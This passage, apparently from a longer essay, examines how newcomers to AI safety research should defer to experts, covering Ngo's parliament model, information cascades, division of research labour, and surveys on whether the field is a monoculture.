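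Ngo gives several reasons against averaging one's own views with other people's. Final results may have no common unit, for example when technical research is valuable under one worldview and cultural change under another. If one worldview implies astronomically large benefits, it can determine the whole result, even if the claim looks absurd under every other worldview. Accuracy also differs from usefulness, since someone who never believes extreme claims will be right most of the time but may miss the one or two that matter most. Finally, many other people are as trustworthy as oneself, so averaging would leave one's own opinion with almost no influence. Lewis accepts that conclusion, but Ngo expects most people to find it counterintuitive.

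His alternative has three steps:

1. Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, judging by its record.
2. Work out which decisions matter most from the standpoint of each worldview.
3. Combine the advice into one strategy. A worldview gets more influence if its advice is more useful, and most of that influence goes to the decisions that matter most to it.

Ngo compares this to a parliament. Each worldview has a delegate with votes in proportion to its weight, and delegates can give way on minor matters in return for control over what they care about most. In the MIT example, the teacher and the uncle would both tell the student not to put too much effort into applying, so she doesn't need to average their views. A comment in the earlier thread applied the same idea to Yudkowsky, whose delegate would get a share of the teaching time for the most promising potential researchers but would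 not get to redirect all the money for preventing pandemics.

One of four objections Ngo raises to his own proposal is that policies are harder to combine than probabilities. If one adviser says left and another says right, any choice will look very bad to one of them. He replies that real decisions usually offer many options, and that two sides can often split a budget. Half the money usually buys much more than half of what a side wants, because each side funds its top priorities first. This reply works better for a foundation, which can support three agendas at once, than for a newcomer on a nine-week fellowship, who can join only one project.

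He also concedes that people have less evidence about advice than about predictions, since an adviser may say what to do in a dozen situations and only one of them comes up. So in practice Ngo would still look at predictions, but only as a guide to the quality of the advice. He would give most credit for predictions that were novel and roughly right, and less for well-calibrated confidence, because someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of succeeding within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 50%.

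Shah agreed that a record of good advice would be the better signal if people could measure it well, but he thought that was extremely hard. They also disagreed about coherence, or how well a person's views fit together. Ngo guessed that its correlation with future impact was about 5 out of 10. Shah guessed 2 out of 10 among people anyone would consider deferring to, because most of them already seem coherent. Neither had data, but Shah's point is a problem for a newcomer, who will probably find several senior researchers coherent and persuasive even though they contradict one another.

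Ngo next worries that a worldview should sometimes have more influence over one person than another, for instance over someone with skills that only that worldview values highly. He answers by imagining the delegates bargaining before they know which world they will be in. Each would trade influence over people who matter little to it for influence over people who matter more. He calls the details an open problem.

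Finally, he asks whether the scheme is far too complicated. Delegates need to understand one another very well to bargain well, and the scheme is meant for people who lack that understanding. He replies that people find bargaining intuitive, and that even when delegates cannot understand each other's worldviews, they will do better by merging policies than by merging beliefs. This is plausible for a few decisions, but he offers no test of it.

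Shah came to accept that giving each adviser's preferred policy a share of one's resources was a reasonable way to defer. He pointed out that the weights would still matter a great deal, since cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources. Ngo answered that moving money would not change much in alignment, because nobody at the time knew how to use more of it. Moving people would, but he wanted deference to play a much smaller role there, because he was most excited about people acting on strong worldviews of their own. His account therefore helps funders more than the newcomers Garfinkel worried about, who mostly allocate their own time and do not yet have a strong worldview.

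### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher behind the natural abstractions agenda, thought Ngo's approach went in the wrong direction. In his view, averaging credences fails because it treats each worldview as a black box with an answer to every question. Most worldviews contain strong claims about a few things and little about the rest, so people can usually combine them without conflict. Ngo's method still treats each worldview as a black box, but uses it for advice instead of predictions.

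Wentworth wanted people to look inside a view and identify the few claims it mostly depends on. Suppose one researcher believes that no system can have two particular properties at once, and that alignment would be easy only if a system could have both. Another believes that a certain approach solves most problems, and so expects it to solve alignment. Both beliefs may have held up well elsewhere, but at least one must be wrong in this case. Wentworth argued that someone who can't yet tell which is wrong should say so, because forcing an answer would make their beliefs less accurate.

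Ngo agreed that examining the details behind a view works better when people can do it, but thought that broad worldviews clash even where they are vague. An environmentalist may know little about the economy and a neoliberal little about the environment, yet each expects the details to prove their own side right. He also said that people sometimes have to act before resolving a contradiction, and that he too opposed forcing an answer by averaging credences. Wentworth conceded that the two of them might largely agree.

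Ngo and Wentworth still differ on how soon to give up on understanding. Wentworth's emphasis seems better for a newcomer. She has years to use what she learns, and she can test a claim taken from her mentor's worldview, whereas she can only follow or ignore a recommendation. Ngo's method is more useful when she has to decide before she has time to understand.

### Ngo's later distrust of the consensus

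By 2026 Ngo had lost much of his trust in the field's advice. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a lot to speed up AI. One of his main examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers justified it as a step towards supervising more capable systems, and it later helped companies build chatbots. He no longer thinks it is defensible to defer to the field's consensus about which research will help.

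Part of this history is in dispute. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the technique, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good dialogue. Against this, Ngo cites an OpenAI result that people preferred answers from a small model trained with feedback to those from a model over 100 times larger trained only on examples. This is good evidence that feedback makes a model more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how much less successful ChatGPT would have been without feedback.

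Ngo's account of his own mistakes bears more directly on deference. In 2022 or 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, he heard its chief executive, Sam Altman, argue that faster progress would leave less computing power unused, making a dangerous jump in AI abilities less likely later. Ngo took this at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He now thinks he had flinched away from doubting a powerful person. He also discovered that he had once downvoted a post about criticism of AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

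Ngo had been in the field for a while by then, and had probably already published his theory of how to weigh other people's advice. The theory could not protect him from deferring out of fear, because that fear can also distort the weights a person assigns. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's description of how deferring to someone's authority can slide into deferring to their beliefs.

Ngo now urges people to become emotionally, socially and financially independent enough of the field to think clearly about what went wrong. He also wants them to state which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it if those beliefs prove false. Independence is hard for someone starting out, as he acknowledged in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* after an organisation withdrew a job offer to him over his political opinions. His call for independence is also hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to find the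 best possible mentor, unless the mentor works outside the field. And anyone who drops the field's consensus because Ngo says so is deferring to him instead.

### What a newcomer can use

A newcomer can use the core of Ngo's method without formal bargaining. Suppose she trusts three people. Her mentor expects AI to outperform humans at almost all intellectual work by 2030, a policy researcher says 2035 and a theorist says 2045. The average is about 2037, which none of them believes and which is little help in deciding what to do. She would learn more by asking each how she should spend the next six months, and why.

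Her mentor might tell her to finish the experiments on hidden aims. The policy researcher might want her to use a model the public already relies on, so that a regulator could act on the results. The theorist might want her to learn enough mathematics to judge whether the method could work on a very different kind of system. She can follow most of the advice of all three by running the experiments on a widely used model and keeping one day a week for mathematics.

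This won't work when a decision depends on a number. If she has to choose between a five-year doctorate and a job that starts next month, 2030 and 2045 may favor different choices, and she can't do half of each. She needs to know why her advisers disagree about the date. She could borrow Ngo's habit and write a page explaining why such AI might arrive by 2030, then show it to all three. She can ask about anything she gets stuck on at her mentor's next weekly meeting.

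## When many people defer to the same few

The new researcher's three advisers give her three separate opinions only if they formed them independently. If the policy researcher and the theorist both started from one well-known forecast and adjusted it, she has partly heard that forecast twice. A whole field can also mistake overlapping opinions for independent ones, even if everyone in it behaves sensibly.

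People who worry about a monoculture may mean that researchers state the same beliefs, such as a date for advanced AI. They may also mean that researchers share assumptions few of them examine, such as that advanced AI will resemble today's language models, or that they all do the same work. One can happen without another. Two researchers can disagree by fifteen years about when advanced AI will arrive while both assuming that it will come from language models, and two who agree about everything can still choose different projects.

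### How sensible people copy a mistake

Two economics papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), showed that an information cascade can form even if everyone is rational. This is because a person who has seen what others chose may do best to follow them, even if her own information favors a different choice.

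Suppose people are asked whether a research agenda can work. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They announce their answers in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the evidence overall is evenly balanced, a person gives the answer her own evidence supports.

Ana speaks first and says what her evidence suggests. Ben does the same, because even if his evidence conflicts with hers, the two cancel out and he goes with his own. Suppose both say yes and Chloe's evidence points to no. She can infer that two pieces of evidence favour yes and one favours no, which makes yes 70% likely, so she says yes. Dev learns nothing from her answer, since she would have said yes whatever her own evidence was. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

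The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually locks onto the wrong answer is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

If 101 people wrote down their own answers separately and then counted them, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. In the cascade, people copy earlier answers instead of giving their own, so nearly all of that evidence goes unused.

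Nobody in the cascade has made a mistake, though. Someone who joins it is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if she relies on her own evidence. But deferring hurts the people who come after her, because they never find out what she knew.

The model depends on people giving crude answers. If Chloe stated an exact probability, she would say 70% if her own evidence pointed to no and 93% if it pointed to yes, so anyone who knew the set-up could work out which way it pointed. Cascades should therefore form more easily over choices, such as which agenda to join, than over carefully stated timelines. They also break easily. This one rests on two pieces of evidence, so a person whose evidence is right 90% of the time should go by her own evidence instead, and others will follow her if they know how good it is.

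Ngo worried about cycles in which everyone defers to opinions that other people formed by deferring. Suppose a mentor is 70% sure of some claim and three fellows adopt it. A year later the mentor hears all three assert it, forgets being their source, and counts each assertion as new evidence favoring the claim 7:3. The mentor's odds rise from 7:3 to about 30:1, or 97%, although nobody has found any new evidence.

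A commenter under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* wrote that in 2018, more than a dozen people told them AI would soon reach some threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. A couple of those people had in turn heard it from others, and the claim originated with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the threshold about a year later. But more than a dozen people had been repeating one person's judgment, and they would have sounded just as convincing if he had been wrong.

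### Sharing beliefs but dividing the work

Even if a cascade makes everyone believe the same thing, they don't all have to act on it in the same way. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a scientific community often does better if some of its members pursue the less promising theory.

Suppose ten researchers agree that agenda A has a 50% chance of being workable and agenda B has a 30% chance, independently of A. If an agenda is workable, each person on it has a 30% chance of making it succeed. With n people on it, A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ), and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ).

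| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49% |
| 9 | 1 | 53% |
| 6 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 5 | 56% |

The tenth person on A adds only 0.6 percentage points, because the other nine would probably have found the solution if there was one. Everyone can still believe A is more promising while four of them work on B.

Kitcher also thought ambition could produce a good split without anyone planning it. In this example, ten people on A share a 49% chance of credit, which is under 5% each, while someone alone on B would have 9%. If people keep moving to wherever their own share is larger, seven end up on A and three on B, which is almost as good as the best split. This probably doesn't work for newcomers to AI safety. A fellow gets her next job by running experiments well on an established agenda, whether or not the agenda ever succeeds, so crowding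 does little to deter her.

Dividing the work doesn't protect a field against a false assumption that both agendas share. Suppose A and B can only work if models' aims are detectable in their internal activity, and this has a 60% chance of being true. The best split of ten people between A and B then succeeds 34% of the time instead of 57%. The field would need a third agenda that doesn't depend on the assumption, and people are unlikely to start one if they haven't noticed the assumption.

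How much researchers talk to each other may matter too. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods and learn from their colleagues' results. When everybody sees everybody's results, the whole group can drop the better method after a run of bad luck, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer links between them, some scientists keep using the better method for longer, so the group takes more time to agree but is right more often. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found in their own simulations that this holds only when learning is hard, for instance because one method is just slightly better than the other. Learning seems hard in AI safety too, because feedback is slow and unclear. But people who expect dangerous AI by 2030 may feel that there isn't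 time to agree slowly.

### How uniform is AI safety?

Sam Clarke, who wrote the post on reporting timelines, suspected that everything people in the community knew about the subject came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". His survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, partly supports that guess. He asked 91 forum users whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written an influential forecast. Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who deferred to all three was not relying on three independent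 opinions.

So many people named themselves that this can't be a simple case of mass deference. But anyone could respond, and people with their own views may have been more eager to do so. One commenter suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. Another admitted that even when they thought they had their own view, hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's predicted dates had influenced it a great deal. The answers date from October 2022, before ChatGPT, so the names have probably changed.

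In a more recent survey, taken in February 2026 before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields disagreed considerably. Asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 varied much more, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook, which the critic thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. If so, views across the field vary more than these answers did.

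This is evidence against a monoculture of stated beliefs, at least about risk. It is only weak evidence about how much newcomers defer, because they could be copying leaders who disagree with each other.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) also found more disagreement than expected in interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a language model with improvements, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. However, the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and asked them to set aside the views of others, so the interviews probably exaggerate how much the field disagrees.

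Four of the 17 interviewees complained that people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, and some of the four said that people adopt the views of a few leaders. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, thought many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". The other 13 didn't necessarily disagree, since the interviewer counted only those who brought a theme up.

Shared assumptions are harder to find with a survey, because people seldom mention them. The best examples come from hindsight. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best Go players, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. Jamie Bernardi said that the field had originally pictured an AI that would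 reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas modern systems get most of their power from huge amounts of training data. Some early safety research studied idealised agents of that kind. Evan Hubinger defended this work because researchers at the time had no capable general models to experiment on. That is a fair defence, but the lack of models also meant that little could have alerted them to a wrong assumption.

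In a 2020 discussion on the EA Forum, one writer thought that too many researchers had come to AI safety through Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which made them likelier to make the same mistakes. As an example, the writer cited Ben Garfinkel's analysis of the classic arguments for a sudden jump in AI abilities. Garfinkel had found that these arguments treated two different jumps as one, the first up to human-level AI and the second from there to superintelligence. A researcher who had started on safety before reading Bostrom's book, and who disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the field was less of a monoculture than the writer thought. Another participant said that many leading researchers knew both men's views well and accepted only parts of them. The writer answered that few people come to the field by another route, but based this only on impressions.

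The replies show that the field contained dissenters, but Garfinkel's example is still troubling because people can reject many of Bostrom's conclusions and still share a confusion they picked up from his framing of the question. Almost everyone who joins the field also thinks beforehand that AI could be catastrophic. In a survey of AI researchers in general, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The people most likely to doubt the field's basic premise mostly work elsewhere, though that doesn't show that the field is wrong.

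The strongest complaints are about uniformity of work, though deference may be least to blame for it. Celia Ford reports in Transformer that research gathers around a few clusters, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a more ordinary explanation, that students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to. A student who joins an interpretability group because it has a free place makes the field more uniform without deferring to anyone's beliefs.

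Money and jobs are concentrated too. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. According to *Have we already lost* (April 2026), Anthropic now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill, whereas in 2024 it had the largest share but not a majority. This is one person's judgment. A single employer can also run several agendas, though they all depend on the same managers.

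AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers are very good at predicting what the research community thinks of each technical direction. It also found that they doubt the field is on track to solve alignment. AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches itself, takes this doubt as a reason to try more of them. Researchers can know the average opinion without sharing it, but if they know which directions their colleagues favour and think these won't be enough, it is odd that more of them don't try something else. Jobs and funding seem a more likely explanation than deference. None of these sources counts projects by agenda, so they can't show how far the field is from a sensible split like six and four.

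### The price of disagreeing

In the cascade described so far, people say what they think is most likely. But junior researchers may also keep quiet because they fear the consequences of disagreeing. Suppose a senior researcher is wrong, and 70 of 100 junior researchers have evidence against the senior view while 30 have evidence for it. If three in five of the doubters say nothing, everyone else hears 28 people against the view and 30 in favour. The majority then looks like a minority, even though nobody has deferred in private.

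*"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, April 2026) calls for respondents to a four-minute survey meant to measure this silence among people who have spent less than five years at a safety organisation. It has no results and relies for now on research from other workplaces, including a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, which it cites for the figure that 85% of employees withheld important information from supervisors. That figure sounds more alarming than it should. The study interviewed 40 people, and 85% of them could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern, which is probably true of most people who have had a boss.

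Ngo's withdrawn job offer is also weak evidence here. He wrote that such decisions make it risky for younger and less wealthy researchers to follow the truth wherever it leads. But the dispute was over his politics, not an unpopular view of timelines or interpretability. It is still unclear whether newcomers are penalized for disagreeing about AI safety itself, and James-Hartree's survey could help answer that.

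### What would break a cascade?

Clarke's remedy is for people to say whom they are deferring to. In the cascade, Chloe would say "yes, because Ana and Ben said so". Someone who hears ten people say yes, and takes them for ten separate judgments, will be more than 99.9% sure. A listener who then learns that eight of them copied the first two should be only 84.5% sure. This large improvement might persuade a funder that the question deserves more work. But the group still gives the wrong answer as often as before, because nobody has found out that Chloe's own evidence pointed to no.

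Benson-Tilsen and Dai disagreed about deference to Yudkowsky. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that people could have kept deferring and still avoided their shared mistake, just by saying that they were deferring. Dai thought that many of them could and should have formed their own judgment. The model mostly supports Dai. Acknowledging deference does help indirectly, since a critic who hears "Yudkowsky thinks so" instead of "everyone thinks so" knows whom to argue with. Benson-Tilsen makes the same complaint about the current belief that advanced AI is less than a decade away, which he considers overconfident and less of a consensus than it looks.

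His *Tools for deferring gracefully* contains a stronger remedy. People should report their inside view alongside their all-things-considered view. Chloe would say "my own evidence points to no, but I'm going with yes". She gives up none of the accuracy she gained by deferring, and the next person gets her evidence as well. Here is how the remedies compare for 101 people whose evidence is right 70% of the time:

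| What people announce | How often the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| Their conclusion only | 15.5% |
| Their conclusion and whom they got it from | 15.5%, but they know how unsure to be |
| Their own evidence, gathered separately | Less than 0.01% |
| Their own evidence, which all comes from the same ten people | About 10% |

The last row shows what happens if Clarke's suspicion is literally true and the whole community's knowledge comes from ten people. Even if everyone else reports honestly, the community cannot do better than a vote among those ten. People may also struggle to tell whether their evidence is their own. A commenter under Clarke's post warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away" with technical reasons attached may think she is weighing the reasons when she is mostly trusting the speaker. The reasons she hears are also filtered, because people tend to repeat the ones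 that support their conclusion.

Benson-Tilsen also asks people to name the source of any information they pass on. Then, if Ana's evidence turns out to be flawed, everyone who relied on her knows to think again. If someone challenges a borrowed belief, he suggests sending them to the person it came from, who should feel more obliged than a newcomer to answer critics.

The new researcher has no inside view to report. In 2026, another researcher, who had talked with roughly 75 fellows on five programmes, suggested that people in this position open a blank document and write out why AI poses an existential risk, without looking anything up. Each place where they get stuck is one of Shlegeris's "sorrys". The researcher who suggested the exercise suspected that a large share of fellows could not do it, mainly because programmes last 8 to 12 weeks and reward finished papers, and because the most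 confused people are the least likely to admit it.

The exercise is useful because it shows her how little evidence she has, but she still has to investigate the gaps. The same writer also recommends spending about five hours a week learning to predict what a senior researcher would say. That would help her understand the researcher's agenda but do little to make her independent of it. If a hundred fellows all fill their gaps from the same few people's essays, they will be able to explain their beliefs much better but will still share the same mistakes.

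Persuading newcomers to try the exercise may be harder than designing it. Benson-Tilsen mentored people at half a dozen programmes, including MATS and SPAR, and watched them go round workshops asking established researchers what was important. He says he never worked out how to make them see that they were uncritically adopting a consensus.

He also points out that each person may lack enough reason to investigate a question for her own benefit, even when the group badly needs somebody to. But not everyone has to investigate. In the model, a majority of 25 people who judge separately is wrong less than 2% of the time, and hundreds of others could safely defer to their vote. A funder could pay 25 researchers with different backgrounds to spend a few months on one question, such as whether interpretability can detect hidden aims, and have them submit their answers before they talk to each other.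 It would be hard, though, to find 25 people who haven't already got their answer from the same source.
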